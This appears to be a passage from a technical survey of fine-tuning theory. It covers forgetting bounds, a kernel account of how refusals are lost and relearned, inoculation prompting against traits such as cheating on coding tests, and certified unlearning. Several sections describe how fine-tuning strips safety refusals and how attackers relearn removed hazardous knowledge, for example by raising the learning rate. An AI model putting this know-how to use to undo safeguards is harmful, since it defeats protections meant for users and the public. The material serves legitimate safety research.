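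More precise measurements near the starting point would not help predict what happens farther away. Su and Zhang prove that two systems can agree exactly within a region, including in all their derivatives up to any chosen order, and still give very different probabilities for outcomes after training leaves it. The fourth-power law for safety loss has a similar weakness.

### Bounding the chance of forgetting

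Instead of predicting when a fact will be forgotten, Su and Zhang bound the probability that its margin falls close to zero. They start from a *linear surrogate*, a simplified version of the margin:

Ŷ(t) = m(t) + η Σₛ q(t, s)ᵀξ(s).

Here m(t) is the margin in the reference run, and ξ(s) is the random part of the gradient at step s, which depends on which examples are in the batch. The sum runs over the steps up to t and has an average of zero, but an unlucky sequence of batches could make it negative enough to cancel the margin.

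Let d be the smallest margin in the reference run minus 0.01, which is how far the sum can fall before the surrogate reaches the boundary. Two classical inequalities limit the probability of such a fall, but they need coefficients that don't change with t. Su and Zhang therefore use the coefficients for the final step, T, throughout. This changes the sum by at most an amount R, which they calculate from the nudges, so they subtract R from the available distance. If d − R is positive, the *Azuma bound* on the probability is

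exp(−(d − R)² / (2Tc²)),

where c is the most that one step can change the sum. Capping the length of each gradient makes c finite. The Azuma bound allows for the worst case, in which every step is as large as possible. The *Freedman bound* replaces most of this worst case with an estimate V of the total variance:

exp(−(d − R)² / (2(V + c(d − R)/3))).

A bound *certifies* a fact if it puts the probability below 5%. For example, when d = 0.5, R = 0.1, T = 40, c = 0.03 and V = 0.005, the Azuma bound is about 11% and the Freedman bound is about 0.01%, so only the Freedman bound certifies the fact.

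The complete Freedman bound uses the measured R and can certify a fact only if R < d. The simplified version sets R to zero. If R were 0.6 in the example, the complete bound could not certify the fact, but the simplified one still would, with a probability below 0.001%. Su and Zhang also set R to zero when they evaluated the Azuma bound.

R measures more than nonlinearity. It is positive even in an exactly linear model, because later training on the new task gradually shrinks the effect of an earlier nudge, which changes the coefficients.

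### The complete bound held but certified few facts

Su and Zhang tested the bounds in 112 conditions, each a combination of model, data, learning rate and random seed. They usually repeated the fine-tuning 32 times per condition, with the batches in a different order each time, and counted how often each fact was forgotten. They left out facts that the reference run had already forgotten.

| Bound | Facts certified | Conditions where the bound failed | Times a certified fact was forgotten |
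|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Freedman | 81.0% | 14 | 344 of 118,928 |
| Complete Freedman | 23.8% | 0 | 0 of 34,256 |
| Azuma | 17.3% | 0 | 0 of 24,688 |

The simplified bound failed on 34 facts, all with R ≥ d. Su and Zhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so they registered two further tests covering 43 new conditions. The complete bound held in all 43. The simplified bound failed on three facts, again all with R ≥ d, but three cases are too few to conclude much about where failures occur.

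In these two tests, the complete bound certified only 15% and 17% of the facts. It certified 3% of the true facts in Qwen3-0.6B. Most of the facts it did not certify survived every run, so the bound is safe partly because it certifies so few facts.

A single condition is also a weak test. Su and Zhang counted a 5% bound as failing only if the fact was forgotten in at least 8 of the 32 runs, to allow for chance across 64 facts. The bound would pass about 70% of the time even if the fact's true forgetting rate were 20%. The pooled count is stronger evidence, since the bounds would have allowed about 131 cases of forgetting and there were none. But no fact with R < d was forgotten, even when the complete bound did not certify it, so most of the protection seems to come from requiring R < d rather than from the exact probability.

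The proof applies to the surrogate, not the language model, and one of its assumptions often fails. For 59% of facts with R < d, the margin varied more between runs than the variance estimate allows. The complete bound still held because nearly all the facts it certified were far from the boundary. For the facts on which the simplified bound failed, the typical variation was 14.6 times the prediction, so the first-order model was no longer accurate for them.

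The measurements also take a lot of compute, as much as 38 ordinary fine-tuning runs for a 40-step run and 68 for an 80-step run. If the fine-tuning were simply repeated 59 times and no run forgot a fact, that would show, with 95% confidence, that the risk of forgetting one is below 5%. At 80 steps, these repetitions would take less compute than the measurements.

A fine-tuning provider could in principle apply the same method to the margin between refusing and complying, since it knows the data and controls the optimizer. But Su and Zhang tested facts rather than refusals, and they leave open whether the method extends to Adam and full fine-tuning. Each certificate covers one fact, so protecting many refusals at once would require the sum of their individual risks to be small.

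### A kernel account of how refusals change

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) uses the one-step kernel formula to explain why safety training is easy to reverse. Its *alignment score* S is the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer.

The simplest case is an answer of one token, where some tokens refuse and the rest comply. Let π⁺ be the model's distribution among the refusing tokens and π⁻ its distribution among the complying ones. When the scores change by a small Δz, the probability of refusing changes by

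ΔS = S(1 − S)(π⁺ − π⁻)ᵀΔz,

so it rises if refusing tokens gain more on average than complying ones. Substituting the kernel formula for Δz, with the training and test prompts the same, gives

ΔS = ηS(1 − S)(π⁺ − π⁻)ᵀK(p − π).

Huang, Chen and Dong split this into two parts. The *driving force*, (π⁺ − π⁻)ᵀKp, depends on the training data. The *rebound force*, −(π⁺ − π⁻)ᵀKπ, depends on what the model already does. If K is the identity matrix, the rebound force is

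−S × (sum of squares of π⁺) + (1 − S) × (sum of squares of π⁻).

The sum of squares is 1 if the model always refuses with the same token and 0.1 if it uses ten tokens equally often. The formula therefore predicts that a model trained on repetitive refusals loses them more easily.

The rebound force is the part of the gradient that comes from the model's current predictions, and it cancels the driving force exactly when the data matches those predictions. Despite its name, it isn't a pull back towards the original model, which doesn't appear in the formula. The paper also concludes that strongly aligned models are less stable, but the factor S(1 − S) counts against this. If π⁺ and π⁻ are equally narrow and K is the identity, the rebound is strongest at S ≈ 0.79 and disappears as S approaches 1.

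### Rehearsal priming

The account also makes a prediction about models that learn a behaviour, lose it and then learn it again. Suppose a model has ten refusing and ten complying tokens, all equally likely. Safety training teaches it to refuse with one particular token, and later training brings S back to 0.5. The model now refuses as often as it did originally, but 90% of its refusals use the trained token. The next table shows what happens when safety training on that token resumes, with K as the identity.

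| | Original model | After training and reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing, S | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of refusals that use the trained token | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Driving force | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Rebound force | 0 | −0.36 |
| Total | 0.1 | 0.54 |

At first, the second model relearns to refuse about five times as fast as the first, even though their refusal rates were indistinguishable when tested. Huang, Chen and Dong call this the *rehearsal priming effect*. Linear accounts of relearning after unlearning are based on a similar idea.

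They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and, for some tasks, Qwen3-8B. They first trained each model on a behaviour such as refusing, then on the opposite behaviour until its score returned to the starting level, and then on the first behaviour again. The longer the first stage lasted, the faster the model relearned the behaviour in the third. This happened for safe answers, positive and negative film reviews, and *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

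They also checked Gemma-2-2B for traces of the first stage after its behaviour had returned to the starting level. The average log-probability per token of the original safe answers was −1.38 in one untrained model. It was −1.15 after 128 steps of safety training and a full reversal, and −1.04 after 1,024 steps and a reversal. The misalignment results were noisier and did not always rise with more training.

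These results suggest that behavioural tests can miss what a model has retained. After a developer trains away a harmful behaviour, a few steps of training on harmful data may bring it back. The same effect could help a provider restore refusals that a customer's fine-tuning has removed.

The experiments are weaker evidence for the kernel account itself. Huang, Chen and Dong say they could not measure the two forces directly, and they describe their experiments as "consistency evidence". Many theories would predict that a model relearns faster if it retains something. Their formula for one step assumes only that the step is small, but applying it to hundreds of steps requires the relative structure of the kernel to stay stable. They rely on earlier work for this stability and do not measure it. They also derive the theory for plain gradient descent but run the experiments with AdamW.

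Their test of repetitive refusals has a similar problem. Models trained on a single refusal sentence lost their safety behaviour faster than models trained on varied ones, even when the later data was ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. They argue that such data exerts little driving force and so isolates the rebound. But both forces depend on the same kernel, so if the instructions have little overlap with harmful prompts, the rebound should be weak too.

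### A linear rule for inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* deliberately uses the dependence on training error. Suppose a dataset teaches a useful skill along with an unwanted trait, such as cheating to pass coding tests. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the trait, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) trained models on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Adding "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts produced a model that answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

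In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) turn this into a linear rule. Before training, let b be the level of the trait without the instruction and e the level with it. Let y be the level in the training data. If training succeeds, the trait with the instruction goes from e to y, a change of y − e. Wichers and colleagues assume that a fixed fraction k of this change carries over to prompts without the instruction. The level there after training is then

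b + k(y − e).

The more strongly an instruction brings out the trait before training, the less of the trait remains afterwards, and the relation is linear, with slope −k. With b = 10%, y = 90% and k = 0.8, an irrelevant instruction that leaves e at 10% gives a final level of 74%. An instruction that raises e to 70% gives 26%, and one that raises it to 90% gives 10%, the level before training.

The first-order approximation gives the same rule in a simple case. Let u be a training prompt with the instruction and o the same prompt without it. Every step on u changes the two outputs in the ratio K(o, u) to K(u, u), so once the output on u has changed by y − e, the output on o has changed by

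[K(o, u) / K(u, u)] × (y − e).

The fraction k is therefore a ratio of kernel entries. This ratio depends on the instruction, so there is no reason to assume, as the rule does, that k is the same for every instruction.

Wichers and colleagues tested whether instructions that brought out a trait more strongly also worked better as inoculations. The correlations below are positive because a higher score means better inoculation, so they are consistent with the negative relation in the rule.

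| Unwanted trait | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on coding tests | Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with wrong maths answers | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Using a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
| Abusive replies | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |

A correlation of 0.57 means that a straight line accounts for about a third of the variation. The comparison also includes irrelevant instructions, such as "Answer in English", so part of the correlation reflects the difference between relevant and irrelevant instructions. Choosing between relevant ones can be harder. For wrong maths answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

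The rule failed for cheating on coding tests with the base version of Qwen 2. No instruction made the model cheat before training, so the rule predicts that instructions to cheat would not help, but they still reduced cheating after training. A more controlled experiment with GPT-4.1 mini supported the rule better, with k usually close to 1 across 32 combinations of traits, data and instructions. The rule also explained a failure where asking for playful answers stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tended to be empathetic too.

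Models with safety training may also refuse the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions often failed to bring out harmful traits in tests of emergent misalignment. In those cases e is close to b, and the rule has little difference between them to base a prediction on.

The trait can also return. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back a suppressed behaviour more strongly when they produced internal states close to those from the inoculated training prompts. We would expect this from the kernel account, since inputs with similar internal states tend to have overlapping gradients. But the result is a correlation in one model family, Qwen2.5, and does not show that the similarity causes the behaviour to return.

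Wichers and colleagues present the rule as a rough model and a way to choose instructions that takes little compute. It offers no guarantee, because k has to come from experiments and there is no bound on the error when k changes. In preliminary experiments on two of the tasks, inoculation seemed to work less well as training went on, possibly because the model came to interpret the instruction differently.

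## Choosing which parameters to train: results from small linear networks

A provider who controls training can also choose which of a model's parameters a customer's data may change. Two analyses of small linear networks are relevant to that choice, although neither is about safety. The first, from 2022, concerns how accurate a fine-tuned model is on inputs unlike its training data. The second, from 2026, concerns whether a fine-tuned model can still learn from examples in its prompt. Both deal with accidental damage rather than resistance to an attacker.

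### How training both layers distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared linear probing with full fine-tuning, which trains every layer and usually starts from a random or zero final layer. Their model is a stack of two linear layers,

f(x) = vᵀBx,

where the pre-trained matrix B turns d inputs into k features and v is the new final layer. As with the single linear layer earlier, training never changes the features of an input that is perpendicular to every training input. But v does change, and it applies to every input. Full fine-tuning therefore fits v to the new features in the directions the data cover, then combines it with the old features everywhere else. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*.

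A small example, which is not from the paper, shows the effect. Let f = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃), let the correct answer be x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and let pre-training give slightly wrong features, b = (1.2, 0.8, 1). In the training data, x₁ and x₂ vary equally and independently, and x₃ is always zero, so b₃ stays at 1. The model's output on the unfamiliar input (0, 0, 1) is therefore v, and the correct answer is 1.

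With very small steps, training both layers keeps v² − b₁² − b₂² constant. Its value at the start, where v = 0, is −2.08. A perfect fit to the training data needs b₁ = b₂ = 1/v, so v² − 2/v² = −2.08, which gives v ≈ 0.85.

| Method | Answer to (1, 0, 0) | Answer to (0, 1, 0) | Answer to (0, 0, 1), unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Full fine-tuning from v = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
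| Full fine-tuning from v = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.63 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

Linear probing can't correct the faulty features, so it gets the familiar inputs slightly wrong. Full fine-tuning gets those right but does worse on the unfamiliar input. Stopping early would not help, because v never rises above 0.85 during training.

### The lower bound and the remedy

Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error on unfamiliar inputs that holds at every moment of full fine-tuning:

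√error ≥ √σmin × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ].

Here w\* is the vector of correct weights on the raw inputs, and σmin is the smallest eigenvalue of the unfamiliar inputs' second-moment matrix. θ is the largest angle between the directions the features use and the directions the training data leave out. The pre-trained features are at most a distance ε from perfect ones. The starting final layer v₀ enters through φ² = |(v₀ᵀv\*)² − (v\*ᵀv\*)²|, which is zero if v₀ is the correct layer v\*.

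The proof relies on the link between the layers. The network can only do well in the uncovered directions if v gets close to v\*. If v starts far from v\*, the features in the covered directions also have to change a lot, which causes errors in those directions.

The bound shows that there is some error, but not that the error is large. With 100 features, a zero starting layer, ‖w\*‖ = 1, the most favourable angle, and unfamiliar inputs with variance 1 in every direction, the bracket is 0.025 − ε. Even with perfect features, the bound then guarantees only that the squared error is at least about 0.0006, while a model that always answered zero would have an error of 1. If ε is 0.025 or more, the bound does not rule out zero error.

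Since φ measures how wrong the starting layer is, the theory suggests training the final layer first (linear probing) and then the whole network, a method called *LP-FT*. Kumar and colleagues prove that LP-FT gives zero error on unfamiliar inputs when the pre-trained features are perfect. This case is nearly trivial, because linear probing already fits the training data exactly, so the gradient is zero and the second stage does nothing. They describe the result as a first cut and could not prove an upper bound for imperfect features. In the example above, the features are imperfect, so the second stage does change the weights, and it happens to help.

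### Tests on image classifiers

The experiments used six image datasets for training and ten others for testing, which have the same categories but different kinds of image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training images → test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on familiar images | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Average on unfamiliar images | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
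| DomainNet: sketches → photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW: satellite images of North America → Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Living-17: some types of an animal → other types | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Entity-30: some types of an object → other types | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL, a similar set from another source | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

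Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten unfamiliar test sets. The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, closely replicate their training sets, and the theory applies only when the inputs change substantially. The theory also requires good pre-trained features. When Kumar and colleagues switched to a weaker pre-trained network on Living-17, full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on the unfamiliar images, at 71% versus 66%.

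They also checked that overfitting was not the whole explanation. Even when they used the unfamiliar test images to choose the learning rate and stopping point, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

The results supported the theory's explanation less well than its accuracy predictions. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. Familiar features moved farther, as predicted, but unfamiliar ones still moved 89% as far, whereas features in uncovered directions don't move in the linear model. LP-FT reduced both distances to about 0.001, as the theory suggests.

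### A second reason: the size of the final layer

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to deep networks through the first-order approximation, which is reliable only while the gradients stay nearly constant. Let φ(x) now be the network's features, V₀ the final layer's weights when full fine-tuning begins, and δᵢ the difference between the correct label and the predicted probabilities on example i. After one pass through the data, the features have changed by

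η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ,

where Θ is the neural tangent kernel of the feature extractor. In a linear extractor, Θ(x, xᵢ) is proportional to xᵀxᵢ, so it vanishes for inputs perpendicular to the training data, and the earlier result follows. In a deep network it usually doesn't vanish, which would explain why the unfamiliar features moved so much.

The formula includes the cause that Kumar and colleagues identified, since a trained final layer makes the errors δᵢ smaller. It also suggests a second cause, the size of the final layer, V₀. The change in the features is proportional to this size, and the resulting change in the outputs is proportional to its square. If the final layer is ten times as large, the features need to move only a tenth as far to produce a given change in the outputs. But they also move ten times as fast, so the benefit depends on a smaller learning rate or on the errors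 shrinking sooner.

Linear probing enlarges the final layer because the usual classification loss keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident. In RoBERTa-base, a small language model, the layer's norm grew from 0.95 to 24.8 on the text-classification dataset CB and from 0.78 to 31.0 on another, RTE. Tomihari and Sato then directly rescaled the layer before the second stage. Larger norms almost always led to smaller feature changes, which is better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be.

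On RTE, LoRA moved the features by 10.6 on average when it started from an untrained final layer and by 4.6 when linear probing came first. That is about a twofold reduction, compared with almost twentyfold in the image network. The worst errors in the model's confidence were larger after LP-FT (64 percentage points) than after ordinary fine-tuning (53), though a standard correction after training reduced the LP-FT figure to 14.

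### What carries over to safety behaviour

This theory plausibly applies to refusals, since a customer's harmless data rarely include harmful prompts. The example also shows why protecting the features of those prompts is not enough if a later layer can still change. Null-space updates address this by constraining every trained layer.

But the main cause of distortion is a new, random final layer, and a chat model normally keeps its existing final layer when a customer fine-tunes it to generate text, so linear probing has no random layer to replace. A follow-up talk, *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, suggested more broadly that only selected parts be trained, such as the embedding layer or a learned prefix to the input. This approach would apply to chat models too.

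Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Tomihari and Sato tested refusals. The nearest safety test appears to be in *SaLoRA* (2025), which proposes a constrained form of LoRA. It trained linear probes to recognise unsafe prompts from the features in each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, then applied the same probes after fine-tuning. The probes were about as accurate as before, so this form of training had left those features largely intact. But a probe shows only that the information is still present, not that the model uses it to refuse, and the experiment did not test LP-FT.

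LP-FT provides no defence against an attacker. It is a fine-tuning method that improves generalization, and someone training a model on harmful data could use it for the same reason.

### Losing the ability to learn from the prompt

*In-context learning* is a model's ability to learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning usually aims to improve *zero-shot* performance, which is performance without such examples, and it can weaken in-context learning. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, studied this effect in a single attention layer, the part of a language model that moves information between positions in the prompt. The layer's query and key matrices determine how much each position contributes, and its value matrix determines the content of that contribution.

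Each task is a linear rule y = θᵀx plus noise of variance σ², where x has d entries and covariance C. A prompt Z has one column (1, xᵢ, yᵢ) for each of n examples and a last column (1, x, 0) for the question. The layer computes

Z + VZZᵀQZ / (n + 1),

where V is the value matrix and Q combines the query and key matrices. Ordinary attention would apply a nonlinear function, softmax, to the weights. The model's answer is the bottom entry of the last column. Without the entries that stay at zero, it is

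ŷ = average over all columns of (aᵀxᵢ + b·yᵢ)(q + xᵢᵀMx),

where a and b belong to V, and q and M belong to Q. The average includes the question's own column.

Pre-training on many tasks with long prompts gives a = 0, b = 1, q = 0 and M = C⁻¹. The model's answer is then an average of the examples' yᵢ, weighted by how closely each xᵢ matches x. It approaches θᵀx as the number of examples grows, and is always zero when there are no examples.

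A developer might then fine-tune the layer for zero-shot performance on one task, θ₀. The zero-shot answer is aᵀx(q + xᵀMx), which equals θ₀ᵀx for every x only if M is zero. Training every parameter to the optimum therefore removes M, the part of Q that matches the question to the examples. The question's own column still contributes the right answer, but the average divides it by n + 1 and the other columns average out to zero, so adding examples makes the fine-tuned model worse, even on the task it was trained for.

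Lee and colleagues therefore propose freezing Q and training only V. The best choice is a = θ₀/(d + 4), and the zero-shot loss is

σ² + [2/(d + 4)] θ₀ᵀCθ₀.

It is the unavoidable noise plus 2/(d + 4) of the variance that the task explains. This fraction is small when the inputs have many entries. With many examples in the prompt, the loss on any task is σ² + θ₀ᵀCθ₀/(d + 4)², because a small part of θ₀ remains in every answer. They also consider adding a loss on prompts with examples from the target task. The table gives the values of their formulas for d = 5, σ² = 0.1 and θ₀ᵀCθ₀ = 1.

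| Training | No examples, task θ₀ | Many examples, task θ₀ | Many examples, opposite task −θ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All parameters | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Value matrix only | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Value matrix only, with the added loss | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

When Lee and colleagues trained linear attention layers of this size, the measured losses matched the formulas. The restriction lowers zero-shot accuracy somewhat but preserves nearly all of the in-context learning.

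### Beyond linear attention

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, using LoRA on different attention matrices. The first row gives accuracy in percent, and the others give the change in percentage points.

| Matrices trained | Humanities, no examples | Humanities, 7 examples | Science and maths, 7 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
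| Query, key and value | +5.7 | −4.1 | −5.1 |
| Query only | +2.4 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Key only | +2.8 | −1.1 | +2.3 |
| Value only | +6.6 | −2.4 | −0.4 |
| Value only, with the added loss | +6.0 | −1.8 | −6.5 |

The main prediction held. Training only the value matrix improved zero-shot accuracy at least as much as training all three matrices, and it did less damage to accuracy when the prompt included examples. The added loss helped on humanities and hurt on science and maths, also as predicted. But the evidence is thin. The test had 1,000 questions, about 250 in each of four categories, so the choice of questions alone makes each category's accuracy uncertain by about three points. Comparing models on the same questions reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Lee and colleagues call the MMLU results illustrative.

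Other results fit the linear model less well. In that model, training only Q should achieve nothing, because with a = 0 the zero-shot answer stays at zero whatever Q is. But in Qwen, training the query or key matrix alone gained more than two points. Training either one also reduced humanities accuracy with examples less than training the value matrix did, although the model learned less. After value-only training, Qwen did better on humanities without examples (70.2%) than with seven (67.8%). Seven examples may be too few for the linear model's formula, which assumes many.

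Neither theory predicts the size of the effect. Kumar and colleagues' bound depends on the distance to a perfect feature extractor, which nobody can measure for a real network, and the advantage of linear probing ranged from 2.5 to 24 points on the datasets where it did better. The fraction 2/(d + 4) depends on d, and it isn't clear what value d would have for humanities questions. The linear models do suggest useful experiments, such as comparing value-only training with full LoRA training on the same customer data. Neither theory predicts what happens to refusals, so a provider who cares about them would have to measure them as well.

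## Guarantees for unlearning and for resistance to relearning

Most of the defences so far leave harmful knowledge in the model and try to keep fine-tuning from bringing it out, whereas unlearning tries to remove it. In a convex model, a developer can prove that the removal worked, but the proof doesn't establish how quickly the model would relearn the knowledge. Two analyses from 2026 use linear or convex models to study the speed of relearning.

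### Certified removal in a convex model

Data-protection law can oblige a company to delete a person's data, and retraining a model after every request is expensive. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, looked for a cheaper update whose result nobody could tell apart from a model that never saw the data. Let U be the model after removal and R a model retrained on the remaining data, both partly random. In the form that later work uses, the requirement is that for every set O of possible models,

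P(U ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(R ∈ O) + δ,

and that the same holds with U and R exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for example, neither probability can exceed the other by more than about 11%. A small positive δ allows for rare exceptions.

Their method covers linear models with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights, such as logistic regression. Suppose w\* minimizes the loss on all the data, and g is the gradient at w\* of the deleted example's own loss. The full gradient at w\* is zero, so the gradient of the remaining loss there is −g. If H₋ is the Hessian of the remaining loss, one Newton step towards its minimum gives

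w′ = w\* + H₋⁻¹g.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, which it predicts for every example, and is trained with squared loss on the targets 1, 2 and 9. Its best weight is their mean, 4. To delete the 9, the developer computes g = 4 − 9 = −5 and H₋ = 2, so w′ = 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

The step is exact here because the curvature is constant. In logistic regression the curvature changes along the way, so w′ slightly misses the new minimum and a small gradient r remains. If the Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance, and the curvature of the remaining loss is at least m everywhere, then

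‖r‖ ≤ M‖g‖² / (2m²).

Strong convexity makes m positive. Without it, H₋ might have no inverse and there might be no single minimum. Strong convexity also limits the length of the Newton step to ‖g‖/m, which gives rise to the m² in the bound.

To hide the error left by the Newton step, the developer adds a term bᵀw to the loss during the original training, where b is a random vector. After the step, the loss on the remaining data still has a small gradient r at w′, so w′ is the exact minimum of that loss with b replaced by b − r. If b is random enough that b and b − r are almost equally likely, an observer can't tell whether the model came from removal or from retraining.

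For Gaussian noise, each entry of b needs a standard deviation of roughly ‖r‖√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. With ‖g‖ = 0.1, M = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, a minimum curvature of m = 1 gives a bound on ‖r‖ of 0.005 and a standard deviation of about 0.05. With m = 0.1, the bound is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 4.8. Noise of a given size also moves the minimum farther when the loss is flatter, by up to 1/m times the size of the noise, so reducing m tenfold can move the weights a thousand times as far. The errors from successive deletions add up, and the developer has to retrain once their total exceeds the amount the noise was set to mask.

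A developer can apply certified unlearning to the final layer of a deep network, as in linear probing. But the certificate covers the whole model only if the frozen feature extractor was not trained on the deleted data or has its own privacy guarantee.

### Certificates for neural networks

Much of the later work keeps the convexity assumption. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) covers the case where developers no longer have the training data, but it still assumes a smooth, strongly convex loss. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) states that the main remaining challenge is checking its assumptions for transformers and other neural networks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that certificates that rely on convexity scale poorly to deep networks because their assumptions fail there.

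*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) does not assume convexity, but it requires training examples to be nearly perpendicular. For m examples and n hidden units, one of its lemmas limits the overlap between examples to at most 1/(4mn). With 1,000 examples and 100 units, this limit is 0.0000025, far below the overlap one would expect between ordinary images or texts.

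Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, need no assumption about the loss at all. Earlier certificates for non-convex models required a smooth loss, and most also required the developer to know its smoothness constant. Koloskova and colleagues instead control the training procedure:

1. Shrink the weight vector, if necessary, so that its length is at most C₀.
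2. Fine-tune for T steps on the retained data, limiting the length of each gradient to C₁.
3. Add Gaussian noise to every weight after each step.

With learning rate η, the certificate holds if the noise in each step has variance

s² = 9 log(1/δ) (C₀ + C₁ηT)² / (ε²T).

Suppose ε = 1, δ = 0.00001, C₀ = 1 and C₁η = 0.01, so that each gradient step moves the weights by at most 0.01. The standard deviation s is 10.3 for one step, falls to 2.0 for 100 steps, and rises to 3.5 for 1,000.

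Spreading the noise over many steps doesn't reduce the total. Over 100 steps, each weight accumulates noise with a standard deviation of about 20, although the entire weight vector started with a length of at most 1. Adding all the noise at once with no fine-tuning, the simplest alternative, needs a standard deviation of 9.7. The required noise is so large because the proof doesn't use how little the deleted data changed the model. The noise has to hide the difference between any two models within the length limit, so at this ε it also hides most of the information in the original model. In a convex model, strong convexity limits how far one example can move the minimum, and the noise has to hide only the small error left by the Newton step.

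A second version shrinks the weights at every step, which also shrinks the noise from earlier steps. But its theorem requires each step to remove more than half of every weight, so after ten steps less than a thousandth of each original weight remains.

Most of the final model's accuracy must therefore come from training on the retained data. The developer can later continue that training without noise, because steps that don't use the deleted data can't weaken the certificate. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter noise formula in practice and report that their method outperformed existing baselines. The noise lowers accuracy, so the method is worthwhile only if recovering that accuracy takes less computation than retraining from scratch.

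### Removal does not make relearning slow

In the one-weight example, removing the 9 moved the weight from 4 to 1.5. If someone adds the 9 back and takes one gradient step with η = 1/3 on all three targets, the weight returns to exactly 4. Relearning takes one step even though the removal was perfect, just as it would for a model that had never seen the 9.

A certificate compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the data. Relearning is a further calculation on the released model, so the certificate also applies to its outcome. If a retrained model would relearn the data within 100 steps with probability 1%, then with ε = 1 the unlearned model does so with probability at most about 2.7%, plus δ. If the retrained model would almost certainly relearn within 100 steps, the certificate offers no protection. Deep Ignorance, for example, was trained on data filtered to remove hazardous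 biology, but an attacker could still teach it the material in 126 steps.

Slow relearning doesn't imply removal either. SpecDef makes training difficult without changing the model's function, so the model can still answer anything it could answer before.

Certificates also concern particular training examples, but a developer worried about misuse wants to remove a capability. A model might still infer the same hazardous facts from the remaining examples.

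Most unlearning research on language models offers no formal guarantee. Xu, Yue and colleagues note in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026) that retraining a large model for comparison costs too much, so most studies rely on substitutes such as accuracy on the forget set (the data the model should forget). These substitutes can be misleading. In Yi-6B, one method lowered that accuracy from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate, but one round of fine-tuning on the forget set brought it back to about 77%.

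### Why some directions take longer to relearn

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, attribute this fast recovery to the directions in which unlearning changes a model. They recorded the internal vectors that Llama-3.1-8B produces on the forget set and computed their *principal components*, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning changed the model mainly along those directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along them, but much less of the change along minor directions.

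A single linear layer shows why. Suppose the attacker's inputs have singular value σ along some direction. With squared loss, the curvature along it is σ². If the original weights fit the attacker's data, relearning follows the error recursion for the linear model, with the displacement that unlearning caused as the initial error. The share recovered after T steps is therefore

1 − (1 − ησ²)ᵀ ≈ 1 − exp(−ησ²T).

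The number of steps needed for a given level of recovery is proportional to 1/σ². With η = 0.01, a tenfold smaller σ means a hundredfold more steps:

| σ | Curvature σ² | Steps to undo 90% of the change | Share undone after 230 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 230 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | about 23,000 | 2.3% |

The calculation is exact for plain gradient descent, so the defender can use it to find how much of the change remains, which an upper bound would not show. The attacker can still cut the 23,000 steps to 230 by raising η to 1, which is stable here.

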